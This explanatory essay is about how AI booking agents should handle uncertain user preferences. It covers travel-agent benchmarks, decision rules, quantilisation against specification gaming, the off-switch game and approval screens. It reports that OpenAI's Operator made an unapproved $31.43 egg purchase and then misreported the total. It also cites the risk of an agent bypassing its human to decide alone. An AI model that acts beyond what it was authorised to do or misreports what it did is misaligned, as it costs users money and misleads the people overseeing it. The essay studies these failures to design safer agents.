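*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents TravelBench, a benchmark built from real requests to Amap, Alibaba's map service, whereas the requests in *UserBench* were made up. TravelBench has 500 requests that need a conversation, 500 that don't and 100 that the agent can't fulfil. In the conversations, a model plays the user with a profile, hidden from the agent, that is based on real, anonymised preferences. Another model judges the agent's planning, use of information, presentation and questions, and each faulty use of a tool lowers the score.

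DeepSeek-V3.2 did best on the conversations, with 82.8 out of 100, ahead of Kimi-K2-Thinking at 71.8 and GPT-5.1 at 71.3. DeepSeek-R1 was good at planning trips but not at talking to the traveller, scoring 76.9 on the requests that needed no conversation and 35.7 on those that did. Questioning is only one of the four things judged, so these scores don't measure the share of preferences uncovered and can't be compared with the percentages from *UserBench*.

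TravelBench can also miss the need for a question when a user asks for the cheapest flight. To decide which requests needed a conversation, Cheng and colleagues ran each one six times with two models, and counted it as needing one only if the models asked something every time. If both models usually went ahead without asking, the request went into the set that needs no conversation, even if a question would have been wise. "Book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon" could easily end up there. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents handle a conversation that other models would also have started, and is a poor test of whether they notice a less obvious need for one.

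*ACCORD* (2026) goes further by varying the kind of preference the user holds back. Some are firm and some are flexible. Others are impossible to meet, so the agent has to say so and find out what the user would accept instead. The rest arise only when the agent mentions something, as when a user sees a fare that includes a checked bag and realises they need one. The travel half has 100 scenarios, each with two to four bookings and an average of about eleven preferences. The table shows how fully the bookings satisfied each kind on average, where 1 is full satisfaction.

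| Model | Firm | Flexible | Impossible at first | Formed during the search | Every preference met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 4% |

*ACCORD* measures whether the booking satisfied a preference, not whether the agent found out about it, so comparing its 0.88 with the 26.3 percent from *UserBench* doesn't show that agents have learned to ask. With around fourteen options for each booking, an agent will satisfy some preferences by luck. The figures for flexible preferences also overstate how well agents do, because an agent that misses one still gets between 0.3 and 0.7 of a point.

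Preferences formed during the search were the hardest kind for every model in the paper's shopping tasks, where no model scored above 0.30 on them. The paper says the same of its travel tasks, but there three of the five models did at least as well on them as on preferences that were impossible at first.

A dislike of overnight waits like the one in the Lisbon booking is probably a preference of this kind. Asking "Do you have any other preferences?" won't reveal it. The agent has to search first and then ask about what it found, for example by telling the user that the cheapest trip takes nineteen hours and asking whether that is all right.

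Telling models to think harder about what they don't know helped very little. *ACCORD* also tested a prompt that made the agent state before each step whether it had doubts to raise with the user. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 met every preference in 19 percent of travel scenarios, compared with 21 percent without it, a difference too small to mean much. Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that it finished only 22.5 percent of its tasks, down from 95.7 percent. A designer could instead have ordinary code calculate the value of asking a question, as in the $29.40 example. *ACCORD* cites earlier work that uses this method to decide whether to ask, but doesn't test it.

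All three benchmarks use simulated users and test models that are old by late 2026. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March, according to Releasebot. Newer models may well ask better questions, so the scores are a poor guide to any current product. The distinction between preferences a user is holding back and those they haven't yet formed should stay relevant for longer, because it concerns people more than models.

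### Learning from past bookings

An agent that remembers earlier trips may not need to ask. Suppose the New York user once chose B from the same three flights. If they knew what they were buying, they value an hour at between $8.33 and $15, which is about as much as the agent could have learned by asking careful questions.

People also choose carelessly, so an agent shouldn't treat a single booking as conclusive. Suppose a user picks their best flight 80 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. If this user bought C on that earlier trip, the probability that *v* is $30 rises from 40 to about 84 percent. The value of a perfectly informative question then falls from $29.40 to about $7.70. The question is still worth a minute of the user's time, but skipping it would now do much less harm.

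The flights that the user turned down matter as much as the one they bought. A past nonstop purchase is evidence of a high *v* only if slower, cheaper flights were on offer. If the user was choosing among the four nonstops, buying C shows only that they don't like to overpay. Inverse Reward Design makes the same point about instructions. An agent that works from email receipts, which list the purchase but not the alternatives, can therefore learn much less than one that kept the search results.

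Even a complete record of past bookings can mislead the agent, because an employer may have paid for a nonstop flight, or the user may have been travelling with a baby or booking for a parent. Many people fly only once or twice a year, so by the time the agent has ten bookings to learn from, the first few may date from when the user had a different job and income.

Past behaviour can also conflict with the present request. If someone who has always flown nonstop asks for the "cheapest" flight, they might mean the cheapest nonstop, or they might have just lost their job and be willing to take a layover to save money. Checking more old bookings won't show which is true, so this is a good time for the agent to ask.

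The agent should be particularly careful when inferring preferences from bookings that it made itself. If it bought flight A last year because it sorts by price, and the user put up with the trip without complaining, the booking history will suggest that the user accepts nineteen-hour self-transfers. An agent that learns from this will buy another one with more confidence. It should instead count only choices that the user made with the alternatives in view, and treat a trip that the user changed, cancelled or complained about as evidence against whatever rule picked it.

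## Choosing an option when the preference is still uncertain

An agent can't always get an answer from the user, who may be asleep when a fare is about to expire, or may have answered one question and ignored the next. The agent then has to choose using what it believes about *v*, the value of an hour to this user. Four simple rules for making that choice lead to three different flights to Lisbon.

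| Rule | Flight | What the agent needs to know | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total price | A | The charges | Ignores everything else |
| Lowest expected full cost | C | A price for each drawback, and the average of *v* | Repeats any error or gap in those prices |
| Smallest possible regret in the worst case | C | The lowest and highest plausible *v* | Depends on extreme values, however unlikely |
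| Good enough: under $400 and under 15 hours | B | The limits | May accept nothing, or accept something poor |

The first rule is appealing mainly because it requires no knowledge of the user. The other three require some, and they differ in how much they require and in what happens when the agent is wrong about the user.

### Expected cost and worst-case regret

With the beliefs used earlier (a 30 percent chance that *v* is $5, 30 percent that it is $12 and 40 percent that it is $30), flight C has the lowest expected full cost, $12.60 below B. Each flight's full cost is a fixed sum plus its hours times *v*, so its expected full cost depends only on the average of *v*. C has a lower expected full cost than B whenever that average is above $15, so the agent doesn't need to get all three probabilities right.

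The average here is $17.10, which is not far above the switching point. Moving ten percentage points of probability from $30 to $5 lowers it to $14.60, and the rule switches to B. An error of this kind costs little, because the two flights cost almost the same near the switching point. At $14.60, B is better by only $2.40. Leaving a drawback out of the comparison can do much more damage, since no change to the probabilities for *v* will correct for a flight that lands after the last train.

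The *minimax regret* rule does not require probabilities. The agent calculates each flight's regret for every value of *v*, then buys the flight whose largest regret is smallest.

| Value of an hour | Regret of A | Regret of B | Regret of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | $20 | $80 |
| $12 | $22 | $0 | $18 |
| $30 | $220 | $90 | $0 |
| Largest | $220 | $90 | **$80** |

This is useful when the agent has no basis for saying how likely each value is, but the choice depends entirely on the ends of the range. If the agent thought *v* could be as low as $4, C's largest regret would be $92 and the rule would pick B. It is hard to see how anyone could know that the range starts at $5 and not $4.

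The rule's choice can also change because of a flight the agent would never buy. Suppose the search finds a 25-hour trip for $275 with no extra risk. For a user with *v* = $5, the best available full cost falls from $435 to $400, so C's largest regret rises to $115. B's largest regret is still $90 and the 25-hour trip's is $335, so the agent now buys B. Expected cost doesn't have this problem, because it scores each flight separately.

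An agent with any real evidence about the user should probably choose by expected cost. In this example both rules lead to C, so the agent can buy it without deciding which rule is better.

### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for aiming at an acceptable level instead of the best result. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), which models this kind of choice, argues that satisficing is more than a way to approximate optimising with less computation, because a satisficer's behaviour changes once it reaches an acceptable level. The agents it studies try unfamiliar options while nothing is good enough, and stick with a good option once they have one.

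For the New York user, limits of $400 and 15 hours leave only flight B. This is a reasonable compromise, with a regret of at most $90 over the three values of *v*. But the limits alone determined this choice, and slightly different ones would leave a different flight or none.

If the limits are $350 and 10 hours, none of the three flights passes. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* finds that exploration doesn't settle when the level is too high, and a booking agent might search hundreds of thousands of fares for a flight that doesn't exist. It needs a rule for relaxing the limits. It buys C if it raises the price limit until a flight passes, and A if it raises the time limit instead. To choose which limit to raise, it has to make the same trade-off between money and hours that the limits were supposed to avoid.

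*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) compares satisficing with service-level agreements, contracts in which a provider promises a minimum standard rather than the best it could do. The paper points out that when a task has several criteria, someone still has to decide how to combine them and which matters more when they conflict. It adds that thresholds may need revising as conditions change. A $400 limit that is sensible in February may exclude every decent flight in August.

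A common compromise is to optimise one thing and set limits on the rest. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies this to chatbot answers, maximising the main quality while requiring secondary ones, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold. According to the paper, choosing a threshold isn't particularly hard in practice. It suggests estimating one in advance from GPT-4's judgements of which answers are better, then refining it with human feedback.

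Using one threshold for all users seems more plausible for harmlessness than for hours of travel, because people disagree far more about the right time limit than about whether an answer is harmful. If the agent minimises price subject to a time limit, it chooses flight C with a limit of 10 hours, B with 15 and A with 20. A limit that suits the average user could therefore easily be wrong for this one.

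### Limits and weights

A 15-hour limit rules out a trip of 15 hours and five minutes, however much it saves. A weighted score such as full cost has no abrupt cutoff, but it lets a large enough saving outweigh any drawback. An agent that values an hour at $12 would choose a forty-hour trip for $60 over all three flights, because its full cost would be $540, compared with $546 for B. Few people would want that trip, even if they would trade an hour for $12 on an ordinary one.

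A limit also protects an attribute only if someone thought to set it. Minimising price tends to push whatever the user didn't mention towards its worst level, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed with a model. A limit on travel time rules out the longest flights, but it does nothing for arrival times or legroom. It also helps less with travel time than it seems to, because the cheapest flight under 15 hours will often take nearly 15.

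The weighted score gives an agent fewer omissions to exploit than price alone does, but it is still a proxy. The full cost calculated here leaves out arrival time, for example, so an agent that searches widely for the lowest score will tend to find flights that land at bad hours.

An agent could go further and give some attributes absolute priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) analyses the case of a single unsafe outcome, in which the agent chooses the option most likely to avoid that outcome and considers expected benefit only to break ties. If missing a connection were the unsafe outcome, the agent would pay $720 for a nonstop rather than accept a free ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of a missed connection. Strict priority makes more sense for disasters, such as sending the user's passport to a fraudster, but an agent that followed the rule exactly would never buy anything, because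 every website carries some risk of fraud.

The agent can sensibly set limits on the few things that hardly anyone would trade and put a price on the rest. "No separate tickets without the user's consent" is a good limit because the agent can check it on the booking page and a mistake could cost $400. This limit rules out flight A, and the agent can then compare B and C by expected full cost.

### Quantilisation

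All these rules depend on someone having thought of the relevant drawback. Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilisation* in *Quantilizers* (2016) as an attempt to limit the harm from drawbacks that nobody thought of. *New paper* (2015), the announcement by Taylor's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the method as selecting a random action from the top few percent of some distribution. An agent that selects from the top 10 percent would be a "0.1-quantiliser".

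The designer starts with a *base distribution*, a list of actions with a probability for each, taken from a source they trust. A natural choice is how often people take each action. The agent ranks the actions by the proxy and keeps actions from the top down until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction, *q*. It then draws one of them at random, in proportion to the base probabilities. If *q* is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary optimiser limited to actions in the base distribution.

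Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the key property. If an action has probability D(*a*) in the base, the quantiliser picks it with probability at most D(*a*)/*q*, because it has only rescaled the probabilities it kept. Let *c*(*a*) be the hidden harm of each action, which the agent doesn't know and which is never negative. Then

expected harm = Σ Q(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ D(*a*)*c*(*a*)/*q* = (expected harm of the base)/*q*

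where Q(*a*) is the quantiliser's probability of picking *a*. A 0.1-quantiliser therefore causes at most ten times the expected harm of the base, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most a hundred times. The guarantee holds without anyone saying what the harm is. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee does better on the proxy.

Suppose we start from 100 past bookings on the New York route, made by people who could see all six flights from the earlier list. The numbers are invented.

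| Flight | A ($300) | B ($390) | C ($480) | $560 | $640 | $720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past bookings | 2 | 18 | 40 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

With *q* = 0.1, the agent keeps the ten cheapest bookings: the two bookings of A and eight of B. It therefore has a 20 percent chance of buying A and an 80 percent chance of buying B. The next table gives the results for other values of *q*, with full cost based on $30 an hour.

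| *q* | Chance of A | Average total price | Average full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 2% | $515 | $765 |
| 0.5 | 4% | $440 | $731 |
| 0.2 | 10% | $381 | $793 |
| 0.1 | 20% | $372 | $806 |
| 0.02 | 100% | $300 | $910 |

The chance of getting A is exactly 1/*q* times its 2 percent chance in the base, so the bound is tight here. A moderate *q* does better than imitation because it excludes the expensive nonstops, but a smaller *q* does worse because it also excludes C.

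This protection reduces performance. With *q* = 0.5, the average price is $140 above the cheapest flight. A user who values an hour at $5 ends up with an average full cost of about $490, compared with $435 for A. The $30-an-hour user does worse than if the agent had simply bought C, which would have cost $690. An agent with a decent estimate of *v* should use that estimate instead of quantilisation, which is for cases where the agent has only the proxy and a record of what people do.

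It works much better if the proxy is sound apart from a few rare exceptions. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs from a language model. The model normally produces each of the first two 49 percent of the time and the third only 2 percent of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so an optimiser picks the third and worst output every time.

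A quantiliser with *q* = 0.5 would pick the best output 96 percent of the time, for an average quality of 0.88. The flawed reward still ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it works well once the quantiliser is unlikely to pick the rare bad one. Price is less useful for choosing a flight, because it wrongly ranks B above C for a user whose time is worth $30 an hour, and B isn't rare.

### Where quantilisation fails

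The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution is safe enough. *Embedded Agency* compares the method to picking an apple at random from a big heap with one rotten apple, which is very likely safe. But it questions where a trusted distribution would come from and how the designer could estimate its expected error. It also cautions that lowering *q* seems to improve performance while the risk rises, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

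Past bookings look like a good source of probabilities for flights, but next Friday's flight has never been booked before, so the agent has to match it to earlier bookings by type. If the records describe A, a self-transfer, only as "one stop", the agent will give it the same probability as B, and the quantiliser will treat self-transfers as something people often choose. The records should also exclude purchases that agents made.

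According to MIRI, quantilisers also do badly in repeated decisions. Suppose the agent picks the outbound and return flights separately with *q* = 0.1, and that past travellers chose something like A 2 percent of the time in each direction, independently. Those travellers took two such flights on 0.04 percent of trips, but the agent would book two on 4 percent. That is a hundred times as often, although the bound for a single choice is ten times. Drawing whole round trips from the base would restore the tenfold bound.

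Carey finds that whether quantilisation gives the best guarantee depends on how the proxy can be wrong. If the true value can be far below the proxy value but not far above it, a quantiliser has the best worst case. If the true value can be far above the proxy value but only somewhat below it, either full optimisation or plain imitation has a better guarantee. If the error can be unlimited in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee. Carey also shows that maximising a weighted sum of the proxy and similarity to human behaviour isn't a safe substitute for quantilisation, because such an agent can settle on a single action, with no limit on how much it can lose.

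Flights mostly fit the first case, since price leaves out drawbacks far more often than benefits. But at most $240 is at stake on the list of six, so a guarantee against enormous losses is worth less here than it would be for an agent running a power grid.

Carey also tested the method on three video-game tasks. In one, a car had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded moving right. In another, a hopping robot had to travel, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which an agent could score by trapping the ball between bumpers. People supplied between 380 and 3,835 recorded attempts at each task, and the quantilisers learned from the attempts that scored best on the proxy.

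In all three, the ordinary learning agents scored highly on the proxy but poorly on the real task, and the quantilisers beat them. But a quantiliser clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The paper's abstract says that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which overstates these results. A fairer summary is that staying close to human behaviour helped a lot, while selecting the best of that behaviour helped only sometimes.

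An earlier test is a closer match for faulty prices. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) put agents on a small grid with one, two or four squares that gave a true reward of 0.9, and one faulty square that appeared to give 1 but was worth nothing, much like a fare with a missing digit. Over 100 runs of a million steps each, ordinary learners couldn't overcome the faulty square, but quantilising, which picks at random among the squares that look good, helped. With four good squares, this method chooses the faulty one only one time in five, whereas an agent that picks the highest apparent reward always chooses it.

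A quantiliser for flights takes only a few lines of code, because the options come as a list and the base distribution is a table of counts. Building one for open-ended tasks is harder. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, suggests sampling many answers from a model trained on human behaviour and keeping the best. Reaching the top 1 percent then takes about a hundred samples, and the post concludes that any gain in ability brings a matching loss of safety. A commenter replies that the method should be compared with systems that don't imitate people at all. In a comment thread on Forethought's newsletter, another writer says that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

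### Later designs that don't maximise

Taylor's method still favours options that score high on the proxy. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, designed agents that don't try to maximise or minimise any measure. The user gives the agent an *aspiration set*, a range of acceptable results on several measures at once, such as buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent plans so that the expected totals fall within the set. At each step, it divides up the remaining aspiration so that it never commits to something it can't fulfil.

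This leaves the agent free to choose among acceptable plans using other criteria, such as avoiding side effects or staying close to how people usually do the task. Dima and colleagues recommend against optimising for those criteria too. They suggest that the agent choose at random, with safer actions more likely to be picked, because a random acceptable action is unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way.

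An agent can fulfil an aspiration in expectation and still miss it on a single booking. Suppose the aspiration is a price of at most $400 and a travel time of at most 15 hours. An agent that tosses a coin between A and C has an expected price of $390 and an expected travel time of 13 hours, the same as flight B. This fulfils the aspiration on average, but neither A nor C meets both limits. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring plans whose results vary little, which would lead the agent to B. Their framework can also limit the probability of an event, so a designer could require a very low chance of a trip over 15 hours.

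The paper proves that the method works when the agent has a correct model of its surroundings. Its numerical tests cover one part of the algorithm, on small random problems, so the paper offers no evidence yet on how such agents perform on real tasks.

A softer approach keeps the score but doesn't always choose the option that scores best. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) makes its agent less likely to choose an action the worse it scores, and keeps the strength of this preference finite to avoid the risks of over-optimising. If an agent applied the same formula to expected full cost with a strength of 10, it would buy C 46 percent of the time, B 37 percent and A 16 percent. With a strength of 100, it would buy C 89 percent of the time and almost never A.

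This randomness is hard to justify for one user who wants one ticket. It also isn't drawn from a trusted base distribution. If the list contained ten thousand bad flights, each with a small probability of being chosen, the agent would often buy one of them.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a method for systems that generate several answers and return the one that a reward model rates highest. The reward model is accurate only on typical answers, so before picking the highest score, the method subtracts a penalty that is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. Similarly, when comparing itineraries, a booking agent could add, say, $150 to the price of any kind that people rarely buy. This suits flights better than random choice because the agent can explain the result to the user. However, the penalty also hides unusual flights that really are bargains.

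### Showing two or three flights

If the user has time to look at a few options, the agent doesn't have to choose a single flight. It can start by dropping every flight that is worse than another in some way and no better in any other. Flight C costs less than the nonstops at $560, $640 and $720 and matches them on everything else in the list, so nobody should want those three, whatever *v* is. The agent can do this without estimating the user's preferences, as long as it knows that people prefer lower prices and shorter trips. This fails if the comparison leaves out something the user cares about, for example if the $560 flight is the only one that lands in time for a meeting.

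Flights A, B and C stay on the shortlist because each is better than the others in some way. If the agent shows all three and the user picks the best one for them, the expected full cost is $570.30, compared with $599.70 if the agent buys C without asking. Showing the shortlist is then worth as much as asking a question that reveals *v* exactly, and the user doesn't have to put a dollar value on an hour.

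If the agent can show only two flights, it should choose a pair that suits different kinds of user. Showing A and C gives an expected cost of $575.70, and showing B and C gives almost the same, $576.30. Showing A and B, the two cheapest flights, gives an expected cost of $606.30. This is worse than buying C without asking, because neither flight suits the user who values an hour at $30.

These figures assume that users always pick the right flight. If they pick it only 80 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time, the benefit of showing all three falls from $29.40 to about $12.80. Most of the loss comes from people who should buy C but pick A. Stating the trade-offs should reduce these mistakes. The agent could write that B costs $90 less than C but takes six hours longer, and that A saves another $90 but takes another six hours and uses separate tickets, with a one-in-ten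 chance of paying $400 for a new seat.

### "Best" and "Cheapest" in Google Flights

Flight-search sites have dealt with this problem for years. Brewin (2013), a product manager at Google, announced a "best flights" feature that highlighted the likely best trade-offs between price and convenience. He described these as "the flights that most people choose", so highlighting them is close to imitating past bookings.

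Google Flights now shows its results in two tabs. The default is "Best", which Google describes as the best trade-off between price, convenience and ease of booking. The top flights in this tab depend on price and other factors, including duration, number of stops and airport changes during a stopover. The remaining flights appear below them in order of price, so an agent that reads past the top flights is using a list sorted by fare.

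Google's "Cheapest" tab, announced in October 2024, adds itineraries and prices from online travel agents, including trips that require travellers to transfer their own luggage or return to a different airport in the same city. Arora (2024), in *Find cheaper airfare with this new Google Flights feature*, calls some of these itineraries "creative" and mentions longer layovers and separate purchases for different legs. Switching to this tab therefore widens the search by price on a small scale, and a flight like A is much more likely to appear near the top of "Cheapest" than of "Best". NerdWallet's *Google Flights unveils cheapest tab for airfare deals* says the fares there may not include bags and seats.

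"Best" is a weighted score, but Google's account doesn't give the weights. Google says that travel partners can't pay to appear in the list and that its relationships with them don't affect the order. This addresses whose interests the ranking serves, but not whether the trade-off suits a particular user. KAYAK also opens on a "Best" order that balances price and convenience, so both companies treat price alone as a poor default for someone who hasn't asked for a particular order.

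A person who opens the "Cheapest" tab can still see the layovers before buying. Arora presents the tab as a way to see the lowest prices and "then decide for yourself what tradeoffs you want to make". An agent that opens the tab because the user said "cheapest" and buys the first result makes that decision for the user. It could avoid this by reading both tabs and adding the top result of each to the shortlist.

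## Getting the user's approval before paying

An agent that has chosen a flight can show it to the user before paying. Proposing an action to the user instead of taking it is called *deferral*. Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (4th edition) calculates the value of deferral in an example about booking a hotel room. Robbie, an assistant, can book an expensive room for Harriet, who is busy, or ask her first. Robbie doesn't know what the room is worth to her, and any value from −40 to +60 (in dollars, say) seems equally likely. A negative value means that she would be better off without the room.

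Booking the room is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth zero. If Robbie asks, Harriet accepts whenever the room is worth more than zero to her. That happens 60 percent of the time, and the rooms she accepts are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

The same reasoning works for any belief that Robbie might have. If P(*u*) is the probability density of the room's value *u*, then

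value of booking = ∫₍*u*<0₎ *u* P(*u*) d*u* + ∫₍*u*>0₎ *u* P(*u*) d*u*

value of asking = 0 + ∫₍*u*>0₎ *u* P(*u*) d*u*

Asking is at least as good as booking, because the first integral is never positive, and at least as good as doing nothing, because the second is never negative. The gain over booking is the loss that Harriet avoids by refusing bad rooms, which here is 0.4 × 20 = 8.

The textbook's example applies a result from *The Off-Switch Game* by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016). In the game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human decide whether to switch it off. They prove that if the human chooses rationally, announcing the plan is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad for the human.

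### When asking isn't worth it

The proof assumes that Harriet doesn't mind being asked. If she would pay more than $8 to avoid an interruption, Robbie should book the room without asking. She would pay far less than that to avoid a tap on her phone, but she might pay more to avoid a call that pulls her out of a meeting. The room may also sell out before she replies. If there is a 20 percent chance of that, asking is worth 0.8 × $18 = $14.40, which is still more than the $10 from booking immediately. Booking immediately is better only if the chance exceeds 44 percent.

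Harriet may also give the wrong answer. If she is wrong one time in ten, whatever the stakes, the value of asking falls from 18 to 15.4, because she turns down some good rooms and accepts some bad ones. How much error Robbie can tolerate depends on how unsure it is about the room's value. In each row below, the room is worth 10 on average, but the range of possible values differs.

| Robbie's range for the room's value | Value of booking | Value of asking, no errors | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
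|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 10% |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −90 to 110 | 10 | 30.25 | 40% |

In the first row, Robbie is sure that Harriet will benefit, so her answer can only do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

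Real mistakes probably do less harm than the table implies, because people are more likely to make them when little is at stake. The paper models this by making the chance of approval rise smoothly with the value of the action. In one version of that model, Harriet answers wrongly about 14 percent of the time, mostly about rooms that hardly matter to her, and asking is still worth 16.5. If she made mistakes just as often but regardless of the stakes, asking would be worth 14.4.

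For a robot with normally distributed beliefs, the paper gives the advantage of asking over the robot's own best choice as

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief about the action's value, π′ is how steeply the chance of approval rises with that value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If people approve at the same rate whether the action is good or bad for them, the first term is zero and asking can't help. This matters a great deal for the design of an approval screen.

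The formula also shows why overconfidence is dangerous. An agent that believes the first row when the third is true will skip a question worth $8. But designers can't fix this by making the agent doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that adding more uncertainty reduces its usefulness most when it has many actions to choose from. An agent with no idea what a user likes wouldn't know which of several hundred flights to propose.

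"The Off-Switch Game" also assumes that the robot can learn only from the human's decision. The paper warns that a robot with other sources of information might have an incentive to bypass the human, learn what it needs and then decide alone. A booking agent has such sources, including the user's calendar and old receipts, so it seems unwise to rely on the agent choosing to ask. Ordinary code can block every payment until the user has approved it, however confident the agent is.

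### The eggs that cost $31.43

In February 2025 an agent bought something its user had neither requested nor approved. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes how the columnist Geoffrey Fowler tried Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites through its own browser. He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He gave it his address and logged in to his grocery delivery accounts for it, which gave it access to his saved credit cards.

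Operator first found a dozen eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to see the final price, but it switched to Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| A dozen large white eggs | $13.19 |
| Delivery | $7.99 |
| Service fees | $4.00 |
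| Priority fee | $3.00 |
| Tip | $3.00 |
| Bag fee | $0.25 |
| Total | $31.43 |

Operator reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout page obscured some of the fees. OpenAI said Operator had made a mistake and was supposed to ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action. The company was also examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", so this may not have been the only such failure. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* dates the purchase to 7 February and lists only Fowler's report.

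Operator's main fault was buying the eggs without asking Fowler to confirm. Fowler had only asked it to find eggs, so the purchase would have been unauthorised even if Operator had chosen the eggs perfectly. The wrong total was a separate factual error.

It is harder to say how much of this was proxy failure. Reaching Mercato's minimum would have taken four dozen eggs at $5.99 a dozen, or $23.96 before any delivery fee. Ordering from Instacart may therefore have been cheaper for someone who wanted only twelve eggs, even at $13.19 a dozen. But the order would presumably have cost $25.43 without the priority fee and the tip, so paying them failed the user's stated criterion rather than following it too closely.

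Operator seems never to have considered buying nothing, which is the clearest sign that it was optimising a proxy. An agent that ranks egg offers by price will always find a cheapest one, however expensive eggs are that week. Operator could have bought no eggs, which Fowler would have preferred to paying $31.43 for a dozen.

Asking the user to confirm would almost certainly have stopped this purchase. It might not have stopped the Lisbon booking. That user did ask for a flight, and the price was low, so they would probably have said yes to "€84 to Lisbon on Friday, shall I book it?"

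### What an approval screen has to show

An agent learns something from an approval only if a user with different preferences would have refused. Suppose the New York user sees "Lisbon, Friday, $300" and a button. A user who values an hour at $5 and one who values it at $30 will both press it, since both asked for the cheapest flight and neither can see the nineteen hours. The chance of approval in the formula therefore doesn't rise with the value of the flight, and the agent learns nothing by interrupting the user.

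For flight A, a useful screen would include at least the following.

| Item | What the user would see | What they might otherwise assume |
|---|---|---|
| Total price | $300, including $60 in bag fees | The $240 fare is the total |
| Travel time | 19 hours, with local departure and arrival times | An ordinary flight of about seven hours |
| Connections | Two separate tickets, with a 1 in 10 chance of paying $400 for a new seat | The airline will rebook them |
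| Refund terms | What each ticket refunds, and until when | They can cancel tomorrow |
| Next-best alternative | Flight C: $480, 7 hours, nonstop | Every flight on Friday is like this |

The last row matters most. In the off-switch game, a human who refuses knows they will get nothing, but a user who refuses flight A doesn't know what they will get instead. They might accept a nineteen-hour journey because they think the only alternative is staying at home.

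As with a shortlist of two, the alternative should be the flight this user is most likely to prefer if the agent has misjudged them, which is not necessarily the next cheapest. With the earlier probabilities for the value of an hour, showing C next to A saves the user about $89 on average compared with automatic approval of A, while showing B saves only about $59.

The figures on the screen should come from the seller's checkout page through ordinary code, not from the model's summary. Had Operator asked Fowler to approve $19.68, he would have consented to the wrong amount. The same column describes a similar mistake with a cable bill. Operator missed a minus sign and reported a new plan at $13 a month, when the page offered $13 off the current bill. When Fowler asked for the full price including taxes and fees, Operator got it right and noticed that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory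 period. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that requiring a total can reveal an error in the headline figure.

### Users who approve without reading

Even a well-designed approval screen doesn't help a user who doesn't read it. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked the browsing of about 48,000 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

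Browser warnings are a better model than licence agreements for a five-line screen about a flight. They are short and interrupt someone who is trying to do something else, whereas a licence agreement is long and rarely matters to the buyer. Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing in Chrome and Firefox. For warnings about insecure connections, they clicked through 70 percent in Chrome but only 33 percent in Firefox. The two browsers' users may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that people don't dismiss every warning by reflex.

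Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent Claude Code approved 93 percent of requests for permission. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. A good booking agent should also have nearly all its requests approved.

Buyers seem to notice the price on a payment page. In the StubHub experiment, many people turned back when the fees appeared at the last step. There is less reason to expect them to notice a connection on separate tickets, which is a good reason to put travel time and ticket type next to the amount, in the same font size.

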